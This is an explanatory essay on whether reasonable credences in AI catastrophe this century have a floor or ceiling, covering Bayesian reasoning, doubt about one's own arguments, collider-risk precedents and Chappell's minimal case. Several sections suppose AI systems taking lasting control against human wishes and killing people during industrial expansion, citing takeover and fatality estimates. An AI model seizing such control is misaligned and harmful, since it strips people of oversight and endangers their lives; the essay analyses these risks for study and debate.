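# Floors and ceilings on the probability of AI catastrophe this century

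## What it means to put a floor or a ceiling on a probability

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), forecasters and philosophers have published many estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity this century. The estimates range from far below 1 percent to nearly 100 percent. Some writers argue that no reasonable person who knows the evidence can put the chance below a certain value, often 1 percent, or above another, such as 90 or 95 percent. The lower value is a floor and the upper value is a ceiling.

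The disagreement became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hubinger backed Coxon, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He was talking about future systems. *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (ZMINA, 2026) reported that he called the risk from existing models "low".

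Many people thought 10 percent far too high. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complained that nobody who predicts extinction has explained in detail how a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone would manage to do it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, had "zero concerns" about extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Others thought 10 percent low. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, wrote that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, accepted that AI poses serious risks but objected to putting a number on them, arguing that a probability implies data or a model and that Hubinger had neither.

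Hubinger's figure is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. One traditional way to interpret a credence is through bets. Someone with a credence of 10 percent regards ten cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim comes true. This interpretation works badly for extinction, since nobody would be left to collect. Another way is through calibration. If a person is well calibrated, about one in ten of the claims they give 10 percent will come true.

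Neither idea lets us directly check a single forecast. If humanity survives the decade, someone who put the risk at 10 percent will have given survival a probability of 0.9, and someone who put it at 0.1 percent will have given it 0.999, so survival favours the second forecast by a ratio of only 1.11. Anyone who calls a credence too high or too low in advance therefore has to argue about how well it fits the evidence.

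Some people who give probabilities have little confidence in them. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent, but he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that inside a laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as if an aircraft maker's head of safety had given those odds of a crash before takeoff. Someone who wants to convey enormous uncertainty might do better to state an imprecise credence, a belief represented by a range or set of probabilities, such as 1 to 30 percent, though people disagree about how to act on such a range.

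### Estimates, ranges and bounds

To put a floor on a probability is to claim that the evidence doesn't allow anyone to believe a lower one, as in "No reasonable person can be below 1 percent." "My estimate is 5 percent" sets no floor because it only reports what one person believes, and "Experts range from 1 to 20 percent" sets none because it only reports the spread of opinion in a group.

A floor on reasonable estimates does not follow from one person's estimate or from the lowest expert estimate. Someone whose estimate is 5 percent may think a colleague's estimate of 0.1 percent is sensible. The lowest estimate in a group of experts may be 1 percent because people who found the danger negligible went to work on something else. Conversely, a floor of 1 percent could be sound even though many experts give lower estimates, if those experts have misread the evidence.

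In practice the statements are easy to mix up. Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent" is a lower bound on his own credence, and in his post he did not judge people who put the probability at 3 percent. The mathematician Timothy Gowers was describing a range of opinion when he wrote, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), that in some circles a 30 percent chance of AI killing everyone within five years "is not an extreme position". He said in the same essay that he did not know how worried he himself ought to be.

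### What "reasonable" demands

The weakest requirement anyone places on a set of credences is coherence, which means that they obey the laws of probability. The credences in a claim and in its denial must add up to 1, and no claim can be more probable than another claim that it entails. These rules restrict combinations of credences but allow any individual value. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher whom Scribner cites, puts the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, while a commenter on the essay *AI might kill everyone* puts the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at about one in ten million. Both can be coherent, though the commenter cannot also assign a probability above one in ten million to extinction by AI in the same ten years.

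Many philosophers add that a person should reserve credences of exactly 0 and 1 for what is logically impossible or certain. This principle rules out assigning AI catastrophe a probability of zero but allows one in a trillion. It does not clearly conflict with LeCun's position either, because having no concerns is an attitude, and he has elsewhere called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which is compatible with a small positive probability.

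A floor has to come from somewhere else, and the rule for learning from evidence shows what is missing. The rule, Bayes' theorem, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A person who starts at one in a million and sees evidence with a ratio of 100 ends at about one in ten thousand, or 0.01 percent, without making any mistake in reasoning. Reaching 1 percent would take a ratio of about 10,000. So a defender of a 1 percent floor must show either that no reasonable person starts as low as one in a million, or that the evidence is that strong. Similarly, for a ceiling of 90 percent, someone who starts at 99.99 percent would need evidence that favours survival by a factor of about 1,100 to come down that far.

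### One permitted credence or many

Some philosophers accept the uniqueness thesis, which holds that any body of evidence makes exactly one attitude to a claim rational. Others, called permissivists, think several credences can be rational given the same evidence.

Defenders of uniqueness worry that permissivism makes the choice of probability arbitrary. If the evidence really allows both 2 percent and 30 percent, then a person at 2 percent has to admit that nothing in the evidence favours 2 over 30, and might as well have picked the number at random. Permissivists reply that people can differ, without obvious fault, in the standards they bring to the evidence, such as how much they favour simple hypotheses and how far they trust an analogy. They also point out that nobody has produced the rule that is supposed to give the single right answer. AI catastrophe is a favourable case for permissivists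 because people with different starting points tend to converge when evidence is plentiful, and here there is no series of past cases to draw on.

Let *R* be the set of reasonable starting points and *E* the shared evidence. The floor is the lowest probability of catastrophe given *E* that any member of *R* yields, and the ceiling is the highest. The two camps read a floor differently. For a permissivist, *R* has many members, and the floor is the lower end of a range within which people can disagree without being at fault. Anyone who proposes a floor then has the demanding task of showing that every reasonable starting point yields a probability at least that high.

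On the uniqueness thesis, *R* has one member, so strictly speaking the floor and the ceiling are the same number. It still makes sense to talk about a floor because nobody knows what that number is. "The floor is 1 percent" then means that the right credence is at least 1 percent. A credence above 1 percent can still be wrong. If the right credence is 5 percent, someone at 20 percent and someone at 0.5 percent are both wrong, though the one at 20 percent may be less badly wrong. A believer in uniqueness can also hold that the one right attitude is itself imprecise, in which case the floor is the lower end of the range.

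The permissive attitude is common in practice. In *AI might kill everyone*, an essayist who puts the probability of doom at only a few percent reports that the philosopher David Manley puts it at about 30 percent, and comments that this "doesn't sound crazy".

Both camps agree that people with different evidence may differ, and this matters for a subject in which some of the evidence is private. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan. If senior staff have seen things that outsiders have not, a floor that binds them need not bind everyone else. (If they merely share a workplace culture, it may not bind them either.)

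### How the choice of outcome moves the number

A bound means little until its author says what it is a bound on. Scribner notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some speakers, and to others the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Four outcomes need to be kept apart:

- *Extinction*: every human being dies.
- *Existential catastrophe*: extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.
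- *AI takeover*: AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people die.
- *Mass-death catastrophe*: more than 10 percent of living people die within five years because of AI. Several forecasting studies use this definition.

One person's probabilities for AI takeover and for extinction can be far apart. One AI safety researcher in 2026 put the chance of AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35 percent. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover leads to extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two estimates gives 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875, or about a 9 percent chance of extinction from such a takeover.

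Greenblatt's estimate of a 25 percent chance of extinction given an AI takeover rests mainly on how little AIs would have to give up to spare people. He thinks AIs with effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But sparing people would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so a very slight motive could be enough. He also expects takeover to kill about half of all people on average. Since everyone dies in the quarter of takeovers that end in extinction, this implies that around 35 percent of people die on average in the rest. For that average to be so high, more than a tenth of humanity must die in at least 28 percent of those non-extinction cases. Including extinctions, at least 46 percent of takeovers would then kill more than a tenth of humanity. Multiplying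 by the 35 percent probability of takeover gives at least a 16 percent chance of deaths on this scale, which count as a mass-death catastrophe if they also occur within five years.

Other people's conditional estimates lead to different results. A reader who replied to Redwood Research put the chance that the AIs would care about humans even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If indifferent AIs would act as Greenblatt describes, that estimate makes extinction 85 to 90 percent likely after a takeover.

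| Outcome | Chance given a takeover | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover within ten years | | 35% |
| More than a tenth of people die | at least 46% | at least 16% |
| Extinction, on Greenblatt's guess | 25% | 9% |
| Extinction, on the reader's view | 85–90% | 30–32% |

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that humans would die passively as factories spread. Levin thinks they would fight back, and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Anyone who shares that view would give mass death and extinction nearly the same probability.

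A bound on the probability of one outcome can be converted into a bound on another, just as an estimate can. If someone thinks takeover is the only route to extinction and leads to it a quarter of the time, a 1 percent floor on takeover supports a floor of only 0.25 percent on extinction. A 90 percent ceiling on extinction would not constrain their estimates, because even if takeover were certain, they would put extinction at 25 percent.

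Definitions can also leave out whole routes to disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms from AI weaken institutions until some shock causes an unrecoverable collapse. An estimate that covers only the decisive route understates the total for anyone who takes the accumulative route seriously. Kasirzadeh also notes that "risk" may mean an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its severity. A person can therefore call extinction a major risk because of its severity while thinking it unlikely. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that September, sees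 a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Readers could reasonably take that phrase to mean 2 percent or 40 percent.

Some of the most alarming statements are conditional. Bensinger and colleagues predict catastrophe *if* someone builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods. Suppose a reader thinks this prediction is 95 percent likely to be right, and that there is a 60 percent chance someone will build such a system by 2100. The reader's probability of catastrophe by this route is then 57 percent, well under a ceiling of 90 percent.

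### How the horizon moves it

The choice of time period works like the choice of outcome, but the periods are nested. An extinction within ten years is also an extinction by 2070 and by 2100. A floor for the decade is therefore also a floor for the century, and a ceiling for the century is also a ceiling for the decade. The reverse inferences don't hold, because the probability may be higher for the century than for the decade.

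How much the probability grows over a longer period depends on when the danger falls. If AI carried a steady 10 percent chance of extinction in every decade from 2026, the total would reach about 37 percent by 2070 and 54 percent by 2100. Few people believe in a steady rate. Someone who expects the danger to peak when the first superintelligence arrives, and expects it to arrive soon, might give 10 percent for the decade and 12 percent for the century. At a steady rate, a 1 percent chance by 2100 is only 0.14 percent per decade, so a person who gives 0.5 percent for the next ten years may well be above a 1 percent floor for the century.

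The 9 percent in the worked example covers only takeovers within ten years, but Greenblatt counts any extinction that such a takeover causes in the following 300 years. The figure is therefore not comparable with Hubinger's, which is the probability that everyone dies within the decade.

Public estimates often differ in both outcome and time horizon. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton as calling 10 percent a reasonable number for AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, and also as saying, without giving a date, that the risk "of the existential threat" is more than 50 percent. These two estimates need not conflict. One participant in the discussion *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* gives a single-digit percentage for AIs suddenly taking over and quickly killing everyone, and a higher one for extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over very long periods.

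### Bounds from 2016 and 2017

Lower bounds appeared early in this literature. In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, published *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016). Open Philanthropy was planning to make the dangers of advanced AI a major priority, and Karnofsky gave the likelihood of transformative AI within 20 years as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". By transformative AI he meant AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

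These figures are for the arrival of a technology that might go well, though later readers have sometimes taken them as figures for AI risk. The probability of catastrophe from transformative AI is the probability that it arrives multiplied by the chance that it then ends in catastrophe. If that chance is 10 percent (a number chosen only for illustration), the robust 1 percent becomes 0.1 percent.

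Karnofsky used "robustness" to describe what a maximally thorough investigation would conclude. He was highly confident that it would arrive at 1 percent or more, and fairly confident that it would arrive at 10 percent or more. This forecast is close to what a believer in uniqueness means by a floor. He did not claim that his readers were obliged to share it. His view drew on many undocumented conversations, and he said that he could not realistically aim to be highly convincing on the point.

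The following year 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, put the risk of a severe, even existential, catastrophe from machine intelligence in the next 100 years at between 1 and 10 percent.

A critic within the field later objected to both publications. A lower bound is easier to defend than an estimate, and it may be all that a funder needs to justify a grant. But readers who see only the bound don't learn what the writer believes, and they anchor on the lowest number in the writer's range. The critic also objected to the 1 to 10 percent range, claiming that most specialists in AI safety already put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Another researcher disputed that claim and offered to bet on it. There is also a case for adjusting specialists' estimates downward, since the people who fear AI most are the most likely to take up the work. The critic asked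 organisations that do this to say so openly, and added that great uncertainty about AI is a reason to publish a wider range, not a low one.

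## Doubt about one's own reasoning as the source of a floor

Any argument that the chance of AI catastrophe is far below 1 percent may contain a mistake. Some people think this possibility is enough on its own to keep a reasonable credence above a floor. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) expressed this idea mathematically in a discussion of physical hazards such as particle colliders. Toby Ord later restated it in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk that also covers AI.

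Imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Its authors have estimated how likely the catastrophe is if their argument is sound. They can't have fully allowed for an error in the argument itself, because that would take a further argument. A reader who wants the overall probability has to add the two cases together:

P(X) = P(X given sound) × P(sound) + P(X given flawed) × P(flawed)

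Here X is the catastrophe, and "sound" and "flawed" describe the argument. Ord and colleagues suppose a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, an error in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

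Suppose a sceptic argues that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 is 0.01 percent. The sceptic admits a 5 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and would put the risk at 20 percent if it were. The case where the argument is sound adds 0.0001 × 0.95 = 0.000095 to the overall probability, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. The total is about 1.0 percent, and 99 percent of it comes from the flawed case. Even if the sceptic had argued for a risk of one in a billion, the total would still be 1.0 percent.

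Other choices for the two doubtful numbers give very different totals. In every cell below, the argument's own figure is 0.01 percent.

| Chance the argument is flawed | Total if risk when flawed is 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.21% | 0.51% |
| 5% | 0.06% | 0.26% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 0.21% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 10% |

The correction matters much less for people with middling estimates. Someone who has the same doubts as the sceptic, but whose argument gives 5 percent, moves only to 5.75 percent.

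### How often arguments fail

An argument about risk rests on a background theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and calculations within the model. Ord and colleagues give examples of failure at each level. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out the decay of one ingredient, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

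The chance that an argument is sound is the chance that its theory, model, and calculations are all correct. If someone gives their theory a 90 percent chance of being correct, the model 90 percent given the theory, and the calculations 99 percent, the argument has only about an 80 percent chance of being sound.

Measured error rates vary widely. Journals have retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. They treat retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws, since journals retract papers only for flaws that are both important and noticeable. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in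 rounding and transcription. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though lives are at stake.

These rates come from fields with settled methods. An argument that AI will not cause a catastrophe is usually a chain of informal claims about technology that nobody has built yet, so it is probably no more reliable than a paper in a medical journal. Experiments also show that people underestimate their chance of being wrong. When people say they are 99 percent sure of their answer to a true-or-false trivia question, they are wrong about 20 percent of the time, and when they put their chance of error at one in a million, they are wrong about 5 percent of the time. Answering trivia questions is only loosely comparable to forming a considered view of AI, but it is not excessive for a sceptic to allow a 5 percent chance that their argument is flawed.

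### What happened with the colliders

The formula's main test case was a pair of particle accelerators that some people feared might destroy the Earth. One worry was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert everything they touched into more of the same. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. An influential paper used this observation to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

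The paper needed around 30 steps to reach its conclusion. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk that the paper reported. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be around to observe it.

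However, when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original bound. Finding a flaw in an argument for safety does not necessarily raise the estimated risk.

For the more powerful Large Hadron Collider, the main fear was black holes. The physicists Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments that it was safe. Any black holes it produced should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown charged ones to be harmless. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Their paper gave no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities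 of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. Such a figure must assume that the physics is right, because any human argument has a greater chance than that of being wrong.

Ord and colleagues asked how low the risk would have to be, if the argument were flawed, for the experiment to be acceptable. They supposed, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths. Destroying the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people, so the chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk given a flaw must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, the risk given a flaw must be under 0.15 percent. They thought it overly bold to assume such a low figure without an argument for it, but conceded that "we really have very little idea" what the figure should be.

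That concession does little to weaken their case for more safety work. If a laboratory wants to switch on a machine that might conceivably destroy the world, it's fair to ask the laboratory for the missing number. Someone who argues for a floor has to show more, because they are claiming that no reasonable person could choose a low number.

### The risk when the argument is flawed

The formula is a weighted average, so the total cannot exceed the larger of the two risks in it. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.01 percent if their argument is sound and 0.5 percent if it is flawed will stay under 1 percent however much they doubt the argument. To raise this sceptic's estimate to 1 percent, a critic has to show that the risk in the flawed case is well above 1 percent. If the chance of a flaw is 5 percent, that risk has to be nearly 20 percent. The critic can cite human fallibility to support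 the 5 percent but needs a separate argument for the 20 percent.

The risk in the flawed case is the probability of catastrophe that the sceptic would assign if they could no longer rely on the argument, and it depends on their other beliefs. A sceptic who is unworried only because they think present methods can't lead to superintelligence might agree that, if those methods did, catastrophe would follow one time in five. Their own beliefs then imply a total risk of about 1 percent. Another sceptic makes the same argument about present methods but also thinks a superintelligent system would almost certainly do what its owners wanted, so they put the risk in the flawed case at 1 percent. Their total is 0.06 percent, and the formula gives them no reason to raise it.

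The second sceptic, like Giddings and Mangano, can also rely on several independent arguments. Suppose there are three, each with a 20 percent chance of being flawed. All three are flawed only 0.8 percent of the time, and if the risk of catastrophe in that case is 20 percent, the total risk is about 0.17 percent. But arguments about AI often share assumptions. If there is also a 5 percent chance that a shared assumption is false and invalidates all three, the total rises to about 1.2 percent. People whose very low credences rest on having many arguments therefore need to ask how many of those arguments would still hold after a single surprise about how AI works.

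Ben Garfinkel, a researcher (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum), has explained why this kind of doubt stays large for AI. Someone who first hears of a possible threat to human survival might reasonably give it a probability of something like 10 percent, and further study would usually make them less worried. Climate researchers can check their models against past temperature changes, but people who study misaligned AI have to rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of systems that may differ greatly from future ones. So the worry persists partly because nobody can analyse it well enough to dismiss it.

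Garfinkel considers this attitude coherent. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent may be 90 percent confident that a clear understanding of AI would lower their estimate to 1 percent. For their expected estimate to remain at 10 percent, they must also see a 10 percent chance that it would raise their estimate to about 91 percent. Until they have that understanding, 10 percent is the right estimate for them.

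But it is right only because they began at 10 percent. Garfinkel observes that when evidence and arguments can move people only a little, their final estimates depend heavily on where they start. Some people who are very worried ask how the world would look different if AI were *not* going to kill everyone, which seems to assume a starting point near 50 percent. Others, including Garfinkel, start low and wait for someone to persuade them to go higher.

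### Running the formula in reverse

Doubt about an argument also lowers a very high estimate. Suppose existential catastrophe is 99 percent likely if an argument is sound and 40 percent likely if it is flawed, and the argument has a 10 percent chance of being flawed. The overall probability is then 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.931, or about 93 percent.

This is below a ceiling of 95 percent but above one of 90 percent. If the risk in the flawed case stays the same, the chance of a flaw must be more than about 15 percent to bring the result under 90 percent. As with the floor, the result depends on what the person would believe without the argument. Someone who would put the risk at 95 percent even without it ends up at 98.6 percent. Some near-certain pessimists think they have several independent reasons to expect disaster.

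Ord and colleagues note the symmetry and apply their method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that their reasoning is wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in ten million, because the remaining 10 percent chance of a one-in-a-million risk accounts for almost all of the total.

### Why a ban on zero is not enough

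Banning credences of exactly 0 and 1 outside logic is a much simpler way to leave room for error. The statistician Dennis Lindley named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland, in which he begged its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

The rule keeps people able to learn, because by Bayes' theorem a person who gives a claim zero probability will stay at zero whatever the evidence. Lindley's example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. A person should give it a small probability, perhaps one in a million, since otherwise even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change that person's mind.

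But one in a million is ten thousand times smaller than 1 percent, and nobody could turn the rule into a general minimum of 1 percent. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1, so a person can't give each of 101 possible winners of a race at least a 1 percent chance. Ord and colleagues mention a similar limit on their own doubts, since nobody could run a lottery if people could never correctly judge that something had a chance below one in a million.

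*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay from the newsletter From the New World, makes a more ambitious objection to automatic minimums of 1 or 5 percent. It argues that probabilities in large systems are often close to 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 20 coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. The essay also argues that scientific and industrial revolutions have begun with rapid progress and then reached diminishing returns, which it gives as a reason to doubt that AI progress will continue all the way to superintelligence.

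The usual reply, which the essay attributes to the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda among others, is that however large the system is, one person's thinking about it is small and can easily go wrong. The coin example shows how far off an answer can be when its model is mistaken. If there's a 1 in 10,000 chance that a prankster has supplied coins with two heads, the probability of 40 heads is at least 1 in 10,000, about a hundred million times the textbook answer. But the corrected figure is still only 0.01 percent, and it is based on what people know about pranksters and trick coins.

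The author replies that a pattern confirmed by a lot of evidence should stand until a critic produces contrary evidence or a definite flaw in the method. That standard is too strict, since a flaw in the Brookhaven physicists' argument went unnoticed for years. It would still be reasonable to assign a lower chance of error to a pattern with a long record.

### Chappell's minimal argument

Some defenders of AI safety work try to get by with as few assumptions as possible. The philosopher Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, set out what he called an ultra-minimal case, aimed at other philosophers who dismiss the whole subject. In outline:

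1. Humanity will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later, because nothing in principle prevents it and nobody should assume that politics will. It may be less than a decade away. Reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1 percent chance that it arrives within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
3. Even if progress is slow and steady, humans could gradually lose their power over the world.
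4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. A 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity can't be confident of surviving is such a risk.

Chappell concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions.

The 1 percent in this argument, like Karnofsky's figures from 2016, is the chance that a technology arrives, in this case superintelligence within five years. The second premise includes no figure for the chance that catastrophe follows. If "can't be confident" means putting the chance of survival at no more than 95 percent, the resulting floor on catastrophe is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05 percent. The floor would reach 1 percent only if catastrophe were certain to follow.

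A 1 percent floor is easier to defend over a longer period, because the chance of superintelligence by 2100 may be much higher than 1 percent. Someone who puts that chance at 50 percent needs only a 2 percent chance of catastrophe after arrival to reach 1 percent overall, while someone who puts it at 10 percent needs a 10 percent chance. So a defender of a 1 percent floor for the century has to add a premise to Chappell's, that no reasonable person can hold values for these two probabilities whose product is under 1 percent. Gradual disempowerment, in the third premise, is another route to disaster, but Chappell doesn't give a probability for it either.

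None of this undermines Chappell's conclusion, which is about what society should do. A 0.05 percent chance of extinction within a few years is more than enough to justify precautions. But his argument is easy to resist as a case for a floor, as he had already conceded in an earlier essay, *X-Risk Agnosticism*.

That essay covers existential catastrophe from all causes this century. Chappell says he doesn't know which way of estimating the risk is best. One could extrapolate from the fact that humanity has never wiped itself out, defer to experts on each danger, or judge the arguments directly. He spreads his credence over all of these methods, and because some of them produce disturbingly high estimates, the average can't be tiny. Anything from about 0.1 to 5 percent seems reasonable to him, and he leans towards 1 percent. He calls these "basically made-up numbers", says he could easily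 imagine someone persuading him to go down to 0.1 percent, and allows that better-informed people may reasonably hold more extreme views.

Spreading credence across methods in this way improves on a bare appeal to error because the pessimistic methods produce their own estimates. If a person gives a tenth of their credence to a method that produces an estimate of 10 percent, and the rest to methods that give almost zero, the average is about 1 percent. That average depends on the weights. Chappell thinks that someone who can't confidently rule out a pessimistic method must give it "non-trivial weight". But a person could fail to rule it out and still give it only 1 percent of their credence, which would lower the average to about 0.1 percent.

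### Tiny priors, UFOs and religions

Readers of Chappell's argument objected most strongly to its first premise. An AI researcher wrote that the chance of superintelligence arriving in any given decade starts far below 1 percent, so thinking it more likely in the present one requires evidence. He thought this evidence was missing because language models lacked abilities such as working out what they don't know and learning it efficiently. He therefore didn't count progress with such models as progress towards superintelligence.

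Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade that follows astonishing progress, and in which a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously, than in a decade picked at random. He suggested imagining a list, made at the end of history, of the 50 or 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. He found it incredible that anyone would deny that the present belongs on it.

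This is a good answer to the claim that every decade starts out equal, but it doesn't quite justify Chappell's minimum of 1 percent in five years. Even if the present is one of the hundred periods on the list, superintelligence might follow any of them or arrive long after the last. Another reader, broadly on Chappell's side, estimated the risk roughly. A 25 percent chance of human-level AI within a century, spread evenly, is 2.5 percent per decade, and dividing that by five to be cautious leaves 0.5 percent for the next ten years. The reader thought 0.5 percent was well worth worrying about, though it is below Chappell's minimum.

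The researcher also cited Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do. The field seemed to be advancing rapidly at the time, but a general-purpose electronic computer took another century. Chappell accepted the example but denied that it weakened his argument. An event can have more than a 1 percent chance and still be unlikely to happen. He said people in the 1840s should have thought rapid progress unusually likely by the standards of other decades, while remaining about 99 percent sure that they would soon hit an obstacle.

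The researcher also appealed to the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The maxim holds for any claim that starts with a very low probability, but it can't settle what that probability is. Several companies are spending enormous sums to build human-level AI, no known law of nature forbids it, and other technologies have gone from nothing to everyday use within a lifetime. The sympathetic reader concluded that its arrival within a hundred years would not be extraordinary in the way a supernatural event would be. The researcher could accept this and still think that superintelligence within five years would be extraordinary.

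Perhaps the most troublesome reply was that the argument proves too much. Part of the case for taking AI risk seriously is that intelligent, well-informed people believe in it, and that anyone who disagrees should allow for being wrong. But plenty of intelligent people also believe in alien visitors and extrasensory perception. One critic pointed out that about 1.2 billion people are Hindus, including far more professors and scientists than believe that human-level AI is near. The same reasoning would seem to require everyone else to give at least a 1 percent chance that Hinduism is the correct account of the universe, consciousness and morality, where the stakes are also enormous.

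The sympathetic reader answered that extrasensory perception and religious doctrines conflict with a basic scientific picture of the world, while human-level AI does not. He added that some of the people worried about AI have relevant expertise, but admitted that outside clear cases such as textbook physics, it is hard to say how much weight such opinions deserve.

The formula helps explain the difference. A person who admits a 5 percent chance that their whole scientific outlook is mistaken does not have to give much of that 5 percent to any one religion, because it must be divided among a great many incompatible doctrines. By contrast, if a sceptic is wrong that superintelligence is centuries away, only a few broad possibilities remain, and disaster is a prominent one. It is therefore plausible, though not required, to assign a sizeable probability to AI catastrophe in the case where the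 sceptic's reasoning is flawed, and the reasons for doing so come from facts about AI.

Ord and colleagues addressed the same objection using the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, so their method might seem to prohibit it. They replied that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses cancel. That settles whether to drop the pencil, but the probability of disaster itself is negligible because there is no mechanism, which makes the risk tiny even if one's physics is wrong.

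*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues for caution when a possible disaster is very large, grants that a rule for acting on tiny probabilities might prohibit almost anything, but replies that the probabilities people give for AI disaster "are very far from tiny". That may be enough for policy. The paper compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against the launch. But its reply doesn't help establish a floor, because the sceptic's objection is that other people's probabilities are too high.

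### Uncertainty as an argument for safety

The economist Tyler Cowen drew the opposite lesson from human ignorance in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (The Free Press, 2023). He wrote that AI would bring the first truly radical technological change that most living people had seen. He argued that nobody foresaw the consequences of the printing press or fossil fuels at the start, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and thought that society should go ahead.

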